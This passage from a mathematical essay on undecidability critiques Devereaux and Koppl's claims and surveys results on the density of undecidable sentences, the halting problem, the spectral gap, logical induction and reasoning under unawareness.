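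With these repairs, Proposition 8 becomes the result about V. No program that stays consistent and only adds axioms can settle every question of arithmetic.

### Decision procedures and decidable theories

Theorem 5 states that if a theory contains Peano arithmetic, no decision procedure δ satisfies δ(A) + δ(not A) = 1 for every sentence A. This is false as stated, because a program can satisfy the equation while ignoring what the theory proves. The program can count the "not"s at the beginning of a sentence and assign 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. Adding a "not" switches the value, so the values for A and not A always add up to 1.

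The theorem becomes true if δ must be a program that always gives an answer and assigns 1 to everything the theory proves. Gödel's method gives a sentence K for which the theory proves that K holds if and only if δ assigns 0 to K. If δ assigns 1 to K, the theory can prove this, and so it proves "not K". Then δ must also assign 1 to "not K", and the two values add up to 2. If δ assigns 0 to K, the theory can prove this and therefore K, so δ must also assign 1 to K, which is a contradiction.

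Devereaux and Koppl assume both that observers' theories contain arithmetic and that the observers' decision procedures settle every sentence in their known-worlds. No program can meet both conditions. In a footnote, they compare using the decision procedure to consulting "the Delphic oracle", which suggests that it isn't a program, but then Gödel's theorem places no limit on it. Alternatively, the observers may only believe that their theories are complete, as Devereaux and Koppl write in the main text. In that case, their known-worlds already contain open questions about numbers before any new word arrives.

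ω-consistency, the extra assumption that Gödel used in 1931, is stronger than consistency, but another footnote describes it as weaker. By Cheng's definition, a theory is not ω-consistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks it. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so it is not ω-consistent. Every ω-consistent theory is therefore consistent. The mistake does not affect the argument, because Rosser's proof needs only consistency.

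The paper's definition of "decidable" causes more confusion. Devereaux and Koppl call a theory decidable if a program can list everything the theory proves. In the standard sense, which Cheng uses, a program must be able to tell for any sentence whether the theory proves it. Peano arithmetic is decidable only in the paper's sense, because a program can list its theorems but no program can always tell that a sentence will never appear on the list.

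For complete theories, the two meanings coincide, because either a sentence or its negation eventually appears on the list. Theorem 3 concerns only complete theories, so it holds in both senses. Corollary 5 fails under the paper's own definition, by which a theory is decidable if a program can list it. The corollary assumes that an algorithm builds the full theory, which means that a program can list it, but concludes that the theory is undecidable, which contradicts the assumption.

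In the standard sense, the conclusion of Corollary 5 is true of any consistent mechanical theory with arithmetic. But such a theory is also incomplete, so it cannot be the full theory. The corollary should be that no algorithm can build a complete and consistent theory of a world that includes arithmetic.

A complete theory can be undecidable. A theory is essentially undecidable if all its consistent extensions are undecidable. The logician Antoni Janiczak points out that we can extend such a theory to a complete one by the standard procedure of adding each sentence or its negation, and the result is still undecidable. The set of all truths about whole numbers is another example. Devereaux and Koppl overlook this in their proof of Lemma 2, where they infer from a theory's completeness that it is decidable.

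### Infinitely many questions, but not uncountably many

According to Lemma 2, an observer's theory always has infinitely many undecidable disjunctions. According to the proof, if there were only finitely many, say τ, the observer would have the full theory after τ steps. This would follow if the observer settled one question at each step and no new ones arose, but new questions do arise in an open-ended process.

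The lemma is trivially true for any incomplete theory, because one open sentence has endless rewordings. A more useful count treats two sentences as the same when the theory proves them equivalent. The river town's axioms allow four states, so by this count there are only 2⁴ = 16 sentences. The theory leaves 14 of them open, and these pair up into seven disjunctions of the form "A or not A". Counted this way, the lemma fails for this theory because there are only finitely many sentences to combine.

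For a consistent mechanical theory T with basic arithmetic, there really are infinitely many. Rosser's method gives a sentence S₁ that is undecidable in T, a sentence S₂ that is undecidable even after we add S₁ as an axiom, and so on. Now consider these sentences:

- A₁ is S₁.
- A₂ is "S₁ and S₂".
- A₃ is "S₁ and S₂ and S₃", and so on.

T does not prove any of the sentences A₁, A₂ and so on, because it does not prove S₁, and it does not refute any of them, because each is consistent with T. Each sentence implies the ones before it, but T cannot prove that A₁ implies A₂, since S₂ is undecidable even after we add S₁. The same holds at every later step, so no two are equivalent in T. None is equivalent to the negation of another, because any two can be true together. "A₁ or not A₁", "A₂ or not A₂" and the rest are therefore different undecidable disjunctions.

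New words can also produce infinitely many gaps without Gödel's theorem. If an independent word arrives at each step forever, today's theory lacks a separate truth about each one. But these are gaps relative to the full theory, and the observer cannot yet state the questions they leave open.

Before the lemma, Devereaux and Koppl make the stronger claim that there are uncountably many undecidable disjunctions. Devereaux and colleagues repeat this claim about "unknown unknowns". It cannot be right for a language with a countable vocabulary. Each sentence is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all sentences by length and then alphabetically. Devereaux and Koppl describe such a list when they introduce the decision procedure. Each disjunction is a sentence, so there are only countably many disjunctions.

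There are, however, uncountably many ways to answer the questions. T can be extended with either S₁ or "not S₁", and each of these two theories has an undecidable sentence of its own, which again has two possible answers. Every endless sequence of choices leads to at least one complete theory, and different sequences lead to different ones. Each sequence corresponds to an endless string of 0s and 1s, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all such strings.

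## How common undecidable sentences are

A consistent mechanical theory that includes arithmetic has infinitely many undecidable sentences, but they could still be rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, yet they make up only 1% of the numbers up to 10,000 and 0.1% of those up to a million.

Calude and Jürgensen (2004), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, concluded that undecidable sentences are the norm. They claimed that, for any sound mechanical theory that includes arithmetic, the chance that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the chance that a sentence of length n is true stays above some positive number. If both claims were right, almost every long truth would be unprovable.

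### Complexity minus length

Even a simple theory can prove "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number n, including numbers that have no short description. Chaitin's principle that a theory cannot prove theorems much more complex than itself is therefore false if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. Calude and Jürgensen wanted to find a version of the principle that holds.

They therefore subtracted the sentence's length from its complexity, giving the measure δ(x) = H(x) − |x|. Here |x| is the length of the sentence x, and H(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, counting only programs that mark their own end. However complicated n is, "n + 1 = 1 + n" has a low δ, because a program only slightly longer than the sentence can print it.

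They proved that every theorem of a given theory has a δ below some bound, and that the share of n-symbol strings with a δ below any fixed bound tends to zero as n grows. The share shrinks because most strings are random, and a program that prints a random string has to contain the whole string plus extra information marking where it ends. From these two results they inferred that provable sentences become rare as sentences get longer.

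However, the bound on δ does not depend on whether a sentence is provable. Grenet (2018), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrected a mistake in the original definition and filled in a missing step. A program can read a formula followed by a marker such as "++", which never occurs in a grammatical formula, and print the formula without the marker, so H(x) is at most |x| plus a constant. Grenet notes that this method works for every grammatical formula, so refutable and undecidable sentences also have a low δ.

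The calculation therefore shows only that grammatical sentences are rare among strings of symbols, most of which are nonsense like ")=+0(". It applies equally to true sentences, so it contradicts the claim that their share stays positive.

To support that claim, Calude and Jürgensen counted sentences of the form "the complexity of x is greater than m", where x can be any string, including one with brackets and plus signs. This requires a language in which inserting a string into a sentence adds only the string's own length plus a fixed number of symbols. In such a language "++" could not mark the end of a sentence, because it could also occur inside x. The proofs of the two claims therefore need different languages.

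Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, gives another argument against the bound. Every theory proves "if 0 = 1 then A" for any sentence A. This tautology is only slightly longer than A and roughly as complex, because a short program can extract A from it. If the δ of some A were far above the bound, the tautology's δ would also exceed the bound, even though the tautology is provable. By Grenet's argument, an ordinary language contains no such A, so the bound holds but rules out no sentences.

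Salehi also shows that any whole-number measure that does what Chaitin wanted for all theories must be very crude. A contradiction proves everything, so it must have the highest value, and a tautology must have the lowest. The measure therefore has only finitely many values, and it gives infinitely many different theories of arithmetic the same value.

### Adding "0 = 0" to every sentence

Provable sentences do not become rare as sentences get longer. For any sentence A, the sentence "(0 = 0 or A)" is provable and six symbols longer than A: two brackets, two zeros, an equals sign and "or". So there are at least as many provable sentences of length n as there are sentences of length n − 6, provable or not.

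The share of sentences of length n that are provable cannot tend to zero as n grows. If it did, the number of sentences of length n would eventually be more than 16⁶ times the number of length n − 6, so it would grow more than 16-fold per symbol on average. But Calude and Jürgensen's alphabet has 15 symbols, so there are only 15ⁿ strings of length n, and sentences would eventually outnumber strings, which is impossible. Since the theory is sound, all its provable sentences are true, so the share of true sentences that are provable cannot tend to zero either. The same argument works for any finite alphabet.

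The trick also works for undecidable truths. If G is true but undecidable, so is "G and (0 = 0 or A)" for any sentence A, because it is equivalent to G. The combined sentence is longer than A by a fixed amount, so the share of undecidable truths cannot tend to zero.

Bendkowski (2020), in *A note on the asymptotic expressiveness of ZF and ZFC*, proves a stronger result for every consistent theory in the language of set theory. As sentence length grows, the share of sentences that are provable eventually stays between two fixed numbers, both greater than 0 and less than 1. If ZF is consistent, a positive share of sentences are provable in ZFC but not in ZF. The proof depends on a particular way of writing variables, and Bendkowski notes that it does not immediately carry over to others.

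An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so its provable share is 1. If ZFC could prove that its own share is not 1, it could therefore prove its own consistency, assuming that it can carry out Bendkowski's argument. So if ZFC is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that it cannot prove that its share is not 1, even though this is true.

These shares mostly result from padding. For any sentence A, "0 = 0 or A" is equivalent to "0 = 0", and "G and (0 = 0 or A)" is equivalent to G. If we instead count provably equivalent sentences as one, every consistent theory settles just two sentences, one provable and one refutable. All the others are undecidable, both in the river town's theory and in arithmetic.

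### Sentences about random strings

Monroe (2023), in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, makes a more modest claim, credited to Calude and Jürgensen, that the share of all sentences that are unprovable truths stays above zero.

Monroe calls a string x random if no program of at most half its length prints it. Almost all long strings are random, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. A version of Chaitin's theorem shows that a sound mechanical theory cannot prove "x is random" for any x above a certain length. If the sentence "x is random" is always c bits longer than x, then for large n, nearly 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ sentences of n bits are true but unprovable. There are at most 2ⁿ sentences of that length, so the unprovable truths make up at least about 1 in 2ᶜ of them.

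The same reasoning applies to some provable sentences. Monroe (2022), in *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems*, points out that sentences of the form "x has non-zero length" are all provable and also keep a positive share of all sentences, which is another counterexample to the claim that provable truths become rare.

Monroe's argument depends on a suitable code as well as binary numbers. In an ordinary written language, sentences of the form "x = y" outnumber those of the form "x is random". If a sentence contains n digits, the equals sign can go in about n places, so there are about n times as many equations, and the share of sentences about randomness tends to zero. Monroe's calculation works if the code stores a sentence as a fixed label for "is random" followed by only the digits of x. But the conclusion holds without this code, because the sentences "G and (0 =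 0 or A)" alone keep the share of unprovable truths from tending to zero.

The share of sentences that are undecidable can be positive but extremely small. If it takes 10,000 bits to express "is random" in the language of arithmetic, the guaranteed share is only about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At that share, picking sentences at random would practically never turn up an undecidable one.

### Counting programs instead of sentences

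The notation matters just as much for halting sentences. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. Each program is a table with one instruction for each combination of state and symbol.

When a random program has very many states, the machine's first steps almost always lead to states it has not used before. Each new instruction is equally likely to move the machine left or right, so its position follows a random walk, which steps off the left end of the tape eventually with probability 1. So as the number of states grows, the share of programs that fall off the tape before repeating a state tends to 100%. We can detect such a program by running it for at most as many steps as it has states.

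Hamkins and Miasnikov count a program that runs off the end of its tape as one that never reaches its stop instruction. A theory with basic arithmetic can therefore settle the halting sentence of almost every program for machines with this kind of tape. The proof does not work for machines whose tape is endless in both directions. For those, they show only that about 13.5% of programs are easy to settle, because those programs contain no instruction to stop.

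Other programming languages give the opposite result. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) considers "optimal" languages, for which no other language describes strings with programs shorter by more than a fixed number of bits. For an optimal language, every algorithm fails on a share of halting questions that stays above zero.

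The proof starts with the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually stop. Someone who knew this number could run all the programs until that many had stopped, collect their outputs and find a string that no program of up to n bits prints. The number must therefore take about n bits to describe. If an algorithm failed on only one halting question in 2ᵈ, we could use its answers to estimate the number and then describe it exactly with about d fewer bits, which is impossible if d is large.

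Searching for proofs in a sound mechanical theory is one such algorithm, so in an optimal language the theory leaves a positive share of halting sentences undecided.

| What we count | Settled by a sound mechanical theory with arithmetic | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| all strings of symbols in an ordinary language | share tends to zero | share tends to zero |
| sentences, by length | share does not tend to zero | share does not tend to zero |
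| sentences, treating provably equivalent ones as the same | two | infinitely many |
| halting sentences for machines whose tape has a left end | share tends to 100% | share tends to zero |
| halting sentences for an optimal language | share stays above zero | share stays above zero |

Hamkins and Miasnikov also show that any set of numbers can be recoded to have any density we choose while remaining exactly as hard to compute. The share of sentences that are undecidable therefore depends partly on how sentences are coded as numbers.

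### Questions that mathematicians have asked

Nobody would ask about most of the sentences in these counts. The record of well-known problems is more relevant to whether a particular question has an answer.

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The continuum hypothesis, about the sizes of infinite sets | Kurt Gödel (1940) and Paul Cohen (1963) showed that ZFC leaves it open |
| Whitehead's problem, about infinite commutative groups | Saharon Shelah (1974) showed that ZFC leaves it open |
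| Are four colours enough for every flat map? | Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they are (1976) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Andrew Wiles proved it, with help from Richard Taylor (1995) |
| The Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces | Grigori Perelman proved it (2003) |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude (November 2026) |

Several of these problems went unproved for more than a century, and the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so a long failure to find a proof is weak evidence that a statement is undecidable.

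In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for an algorithm that determines whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such algorithm exists. Determining which of these equations have integer solutions is therefore an undecidable problem, but Hilbert's question has a proved answer. Calude and Jürgensen were mistaken when they wrote that Hilbert's tenth problem was the only important open problem that anyone had proved to be unprovable. They also overlooked the continuum hypothesis.

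The problems mathematicians pose are not a random sample of sentences. Mathematicians choose short questions that connect with what they already know and seem worth the effort. They also drop questions they make no progress on, or replace them with easier ones.

Recognising a proof is also easier than showing that a question is undecidable. Mathematicians show that ZFC leaves a statement open mainly by forcing, Cohen's method of constructing alternative universes of sets. The same statements about whole numbers are true in all of these universes, so forcing cannot show that a statement like Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable. Number theory may therefore have few famous undecidable problems partly because mathematicians have few methods for proving undecidability there.

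Undecidability can also be hard to see in the record because proving a sentence undecidable sometimes settles it. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking a single even number. So anyone who proved that Peano arithmetic leaves the conjecture undecided would also have proved it true, and it would be recorded as solved. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis.

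The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean settles the question for anyone who accepts Lean's axioms. These axioms are much stronger than Peano arithmetic, so the proof does not by itself show that Peano arithmetic can prove the hypothesis. Many unsolved problems may be undecidable even from Lean's axioms, and we cannot infer how many from the problems already solved.

The busy beaver problem provides an unselected sample of halting sentences because it covers every program with a given number of states. Hamkins and Miasnikov's formula gives (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs with n states, which is 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, for n = 5. The proof of the value of BB(5) settles whether each program with five states or fewer halts on a blank tape. If ZF is sound, however, at least one such halting sentence about a 215-state machine is undecidable in ZF.

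### The spectral gap

Some problems in physics are also undecidable. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015) that no algorithm can always determine whether a quantum material has a spectral gap.

The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In the model, identical particles sit on a flat square grid, and each interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. The question is whether the gap stays above some positive amount as the grid grows without limit, or closes. Whether the gap closes affects how the material behaves at low temperatures.

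Cubitt and his colleagues showed how to turn any program into a rule of interaction, so that whether the gap closes depends on whether the program stops. An algorithm that could answer this question for every material would therefore solve the halting problem. Since undecidable problems lead to undecidable sentences, every sound mechanical theory that can describe these materials leaves the question open for at least one of them.

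This is undecidability in the strict sense, but it requires an infinite grid. For a finite grid, an algorithm can calculate the gap to any accuracy, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The materials are also artificial, because their particles need many internal states and carefully designed interactions. The theorem shows that no general method works for every material in the model, but it does not show that physicists will often meet a material whose gap they cannot determine.

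### Open-ended evolution

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil proved a link between undecidability and open-ended evolution. They treat an evolving system as a computation that can pass through infinitely many states. Asking whether an organism will ever adapt to its environment is then similar to asking whether a program will ever stop.

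They define strong open-ended evolution by the growth of complexity, using measures that are low for both repetitive and random states. They prove that if the questions about adaptation are decidable, there is an absolute limit to how steadily this complexity can grow. Some questions about the adapted states of a system with strong open-ended evolution must therefore be undecidable.

The result depends on this definition. A town that opens a new numbered attraction every day never stops producing new things, but an algorithm can calculate which day any given attraction will open. Devereaux and Koppl's looser definition covers such cases, so an open-ended process in their sense need not be undecidable.

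In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues looked for related behaviour in simulations. A Boolean network consists of nodes that are each on or off. A table for each node determines its next state from the states of the nodes connected to it. Biologists use such networks as simple models of genes that regulate one another.

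The study simulated networks of 100 nodes for a million steps each, with 1,000 random networks for each average number of connections per node, from 1.1 to 4.5. It compared ordinary networks with five modified kinds. One occasionally switches between whole sets of tables, and another randomly flips table entries. The other three use rules inspired by logics that allow contradictions, by the logic of possibility and necessity, and by quantum mechanics.

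The score Ω is higher for a network that settles into one repeating cycle of states, leaves it and settles into another. Each such episode contributes the length of the cycle multiplied by the time the network spends in it, and Ω is the sum of these products divided by the square of the total time. A network that stays in one four-state cycle from the start scores about 0.004 after 1,000 steps and 0.000004 after a million. A network that keeps moving to new states and never returns to an old one also scores close to zero.

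Ordinary networks scored close to zero. When all nodes updated together, networks that switched between sets of tables scored highest with a small or moderate number of connections, and networks with rules about possibility and necessity scored highest with a large number. When the wiring was less even and a random group of nodes updated at each step, switching between sets of tables no longer gave an advantage.

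These simulations do not show undecidability in the strict sense. A network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If its rules involve no chance, a finite check can determine its whole future, as it can for a computer with limited memory. If they involve chance, we can use a finite table to calculate the probability of ever reaching a given state. Both methods would take far too long in practice, but Hibbard attributes this gap between principle and practice to limited resources.

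The unusual logics do not change this, because the simulation converts every value to on or off before recording the network's state. López-Díaz and colleagues also show that Ω tends to zero as time grows for any network of fixed size.

In an abstract posted in December 2025, López-Díaz and colleagues presented Ω as a measure of open-ended evolution. In the revised paper, they call it a diagnostic for one aspect of open-ended evolution, the appearance of new recurring patterns within a limited time, and describe the mechanisms as "undecidability-adjacent". They also acknowledge that their simulations cannot represent the appearance of new kinds of variables, because the nodes and possible states are fixed in advance.

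## What an agent can do with a question it cannot settle

An agent often has to act while its theory leaves a question open. If it can state the question, it can give each answer a probability. If it lacks the words, it can allow for possibilities it cannot yet describe. It can also pick an answer by custom, taste or chance, or add an answer to its theory.

### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

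*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will print. The person may not have seen the input, or may know the program and the input but not have finished working out the result. Probability theory handles missing observations well but does not account for unfinished calculations. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require an agent to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

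The laws of probability allow an undecidable sentence to have a probability between 0 and 1, but it is difficult to assign coherent probabilities to all sentences at once. Probabilities are coherent with a theory if every theorem gets 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the theory rules out both being true.

No program can calculate coherent probabilities for a consistent mechanical theory T that includes basic arithmetic. Suppose a program could do so to any accuracy. We could then go through the sentences one at a time, starting with A. The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, so at least one is above zero. We run the program until it finds one with a probability above zero, and accept that sentence. We then do the same for B, using the probability that the accepted sentence and B are both true, and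 the probability that the accepted sentence and "not B" are both true. The accepted sentences never contradict T, because anything T refutes has probability zero. This procedure would therefore complete T, which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem rules out.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude in *Embedded Agency* that an agent must choose between probabilities it cannot compute and probabilities that are inconsistent. They argue that starting with inconsistent probabilities and correcting them as proofs arrive also fails. Every computable assignment the agent might consider conflicts with some consequence of the theory, so none of its hypotheses is correct. Its beliefs can therefore swing back and forth instead of approaching sensible values.

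Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for the most accessible coherent probabilities. They complete Peano arithmetic by trial and error from several starting assumptions and take a weighted average of the results. If two completions have equal weight and only one contains A, A gets probability 0.5. These probabilities are coherent, but a program can reach them only in the limit. The agent never knows how close its current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice.

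In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman introduced a natural extra rule. The probability that some number has a property should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Statements about calculations with particular numbers already have probability 0 or 1. Gaifman's rule extends this to statements about "some number" or "every number", and to the more complicated statements built from these. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities, so no program can produce guesses that converge to them.

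### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues give up exact coherence on any particular day. Their program, a logical inductor, sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow search keeps adding theorems to a list.

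Imaginary traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader follows an efficient strategy, meaning that the time a computer needs to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to the sentences that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them.

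A trader can also profit from undecidable disjunctions. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theory has proved "A or B", at least one of the two holdings must be worth $10, although the theory never settles which, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever. To prevent this, the prices of A and B must approach values that add up to at least $1.

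The program that sets the prices can list all the efficient strategies. On day n it combines the first n of them, giving later strategies smaller weights and each strategy a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined trades cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever open sentences are true. Over all days, the combination gains less than $1. If any strategy could gain without limit, the combination could too, because that strategy's weight in the combination is fixed and the budgets limit the losses of the others. So no efficient strategy exploits the prices.

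Suitable prices exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the program could not find a price that prevented the trader from profiting. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, the trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

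The criterion guarantees that every price converges, because otherwise a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. It also guarantees that the final prices are coherent, and that the final price of an undecidable sentence is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price of an undecidable sentence A sank towards zero, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, getting at least one share each time. The trader would never spend more than $1, but because the theory does not refute A, the possible value of the shares would grow without limit.

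Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. The price of the claim for each input eventually approaches $1 well before the run finishes. If no efficient method predicts certain very distant digits of π, the claim that such a digit is a 7 gets a price of about 10 cents.

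### What the price of an undecidable sentence is worth

Suppose the lamp at the ferry landing will never light, but the agent's theory cannot prove this. A logical inductor's price for "the lamp stays dark for the first n steps" approaches $1 for every n, but its price for "the lamp will never light" approaches something less than $1. The inductor therefore stays uncertain forever, while an agent that guesses "never" until the lamp lights ends up with the right answer. Gaifman's rule would remove the inductor's uncertainty, but no program could then calculate the prices. However, the guessing rule covers only halting sentences, whereas a logical inductor prices every sentence in the language, and the prices it approaches are coherent.

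The guarantees also do not determine the price of an undecidable sentence. The theory proves neither A nor "not A", so trading only keeps their prices consistent with each other and with the prices of related sentences. A price of 30 cents for A and 70 cents for "not A" can be just as coherent as the reverse. If an agent later accepts A because of an observation, it can switch to probabilities conditional on A, which satisfy the criterion for the theory with A added.

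Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It finds each day's prices by trying one candidate after another and checking each against the possible combinations of true and false. A hundred sentences can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The paper gives no definite running time, because this depends on details such as the order in which the program lists the traders.

Even with a faster version, the agent would not know when to trust a price. As with verdicts that settle in the limit, no program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The criterion also allows any finite number of bad days, so a logical inductor could satisfy it and still set every price to zero on the day the agent has to decide.

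Logical induction has remained mainly a theoretical tool. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses its use for artificial agents that can read one another's programs. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a time limit that the other agent will cooperate. Without a proof, it acts the same way however strong the other evidence is. A logical inductor would instead assign a probability to the other agent's cooperation and update it as the search for a proof continued.

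### Making room for new possibilities

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences in a language its designers have fixed, so it does not help a traveller who has never heard of cable cars. Logics of unawareness describe such a person. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a logic in which each person has a list of sentences they are aware of. A person explicitly knows a sentence only if it is on their list and is true in every state they consider possible. "The cable car runs or it does not" is true in every state, so the standard model implies that the traveller knows it, but in Fagin and Halpern's logic the traveller does not explicitly know it because it is not on their list.

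In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a model with a separate set of states for each vocabulary. Each of the river town's eight states corresponds to two of the 16 states in the vocabulary that includes the cable car, one where the cable car runs and one where it doesn't. A traveller can reason with the eight states while a better-informed neighbour reasons with the 16, and the neighbour can also reason about what the traveller believes.

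These models show what changes when someone learns a new word, but not how the person's probabilities should change. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same.

Suppose a traveller expects a visitor to leave town by road with probability 0.6 and by ferry with probability 0.4. The traveller then hears about the cable car and gives it a probability of 0.2. This leaves 0.8 to divide between the road and the ferry. Keeping their ratio at 3 to 2 gives the road 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the ferry 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Karni and Vierø call the rule of preserving this ratio "reverse Bayesianism". If the traveller later learns that the visitor did not take the cable car, Bayes' rule restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

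They derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. One is that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change a person's preferences between bets on the old ones. Before hearing about the cable car, the traveller places the same value, $1.20, on a bet that pays $2 if the visitor takes the road and a bet that pays $3 if the visitor takes the ferry. Afterwards, each bet is worth 96 cents, so the traveller still has no reason to prefer either.

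The rule fails when the new possibility affects the old ones unequally. If the cable car leaves from the ferry landing, all its passengers may be people who would otherwise have taken the ferry. Reasonable probabilities would then be 0.6 for the road, 0.2 for the ferry and 0.2 for the cable car. The ratio of road to ferry changes from 3:2 to 3:1, which gives the traveller good reason to prefer the bet on the road.

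A new idea can also give an agent more reason to expect one of the old outcomes. Suppose a traveller gives the ferry a 0.6 chance of running tomorrow and a 0.4 chance of staying idle, and then learns that crews can go on strike. If a strike has a probability of 0.25 and would certainly stop the ferry, the chance that it runs falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The ratio of running to staying idle changes from 3:2 to 9:11, although there are still only two outcomes. A defender of the rule could reply that the old probabilities assumed there would be no strike, and that their ratio is unchanged in that case. But the traveller then has to decide which of the new possibilities correspond to the old ones, and the rule does not determine which do.

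The rule also does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get, and it applies only after someone has thought of that possibility. In later work, Karni and Vierø model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. If the town has opened a new route about every 20 years, the traveller could sensibly reserve a probability of 0.05 for "some way out of town that I have not thought of" in the coming year. This partly answers Kauffman and Roli's argument that nobody can assign probabilities without a list of outcomes. The traveller can estimate the chance of a surprise from past surprises, but still cannot tell how fast, safe or expensive the new route will be.

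### Custom, taste and chance

Devereaux and Koppl argue that nonlogical search can reach truths that deduction misses. They imagine a Group A that reasons only from a theory. The theory is consistent and complete for the world the group knows, but it cannot prove some truth about the wider world. Group B combines logical reasoning with a nonlogical guide to that truth, such as a sense of beauty, so it has an advantage in decisions where the truth matters.

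In the river town, Group A might reason about the road, the bridge and the ferry, and stay home when all three are closed. Group B might go for walks on the hill because its members like the view, and find the cable car there, even though the town's theory gave them no reason to look.

The example shows that nonlogical search can succeed, but Group B succeeds only because the example gives it a taste that leads to the truth. A third group that preferred walking along the river would find nothing. Devereaux and Koppl accept that such search does not guarantee the best solution, and that we cannot rank these methods objectively.

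How to tell a true find from a false one depends on the question. The people on the hill can see whether the cable car is running. Devereaux and Koppl also mention Henri Poincaré, who thought a sense of beauty helps mathematicians choose among ideas. A mathematician who finds a conjecture this way can still look for a proof. In both cases taste guides the search, but people decide what to believe by observation or proof.

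Some guesses are harder to test, as the lamp shows.

| Guess | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp will light | the lamp eventually lights | watching never reveals the mistake |
| The lamp will never light | watching never confirms it | the lamp eventually lights |

Suppose an agent adds a guess about whether a program stops to a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. If the agent guesses that the program never stops, but it does, the theory becomes inconsistent, because the steps of the run can be turned into a proof that the program stops. If the agent guesses that the program stops, but it never does, no contradiction follows unless the original theory can prove that the program runs forever. An agent that wants to discover its mistakes should therefore guess that the program never stops.

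Devereaux and Koppl also suggest a social test. Customs that make it harder for people to coordinate cannot spread far, while people notice and copy the ones that work, so a greater variety of customs means more experiments.

People who copy customs need a way to tell good ones from lucky ones. Suppose 1,024 groups each predict the answers to ten yes-or-no questions using a rule no better than a coin toss. On average, one group will get all ten right. People who copy its rule because of this record will do no better than chance on the next question. They should first test the rule on ten new questions, because a useless rule would get all ten right only one time in 1,024.

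Devereaux and Koppl expect customs and tastes to fragment in large, fast-changing societies, where testing them becomes harder. This fragmentation also makes it harder to tell which customs are worth copying.

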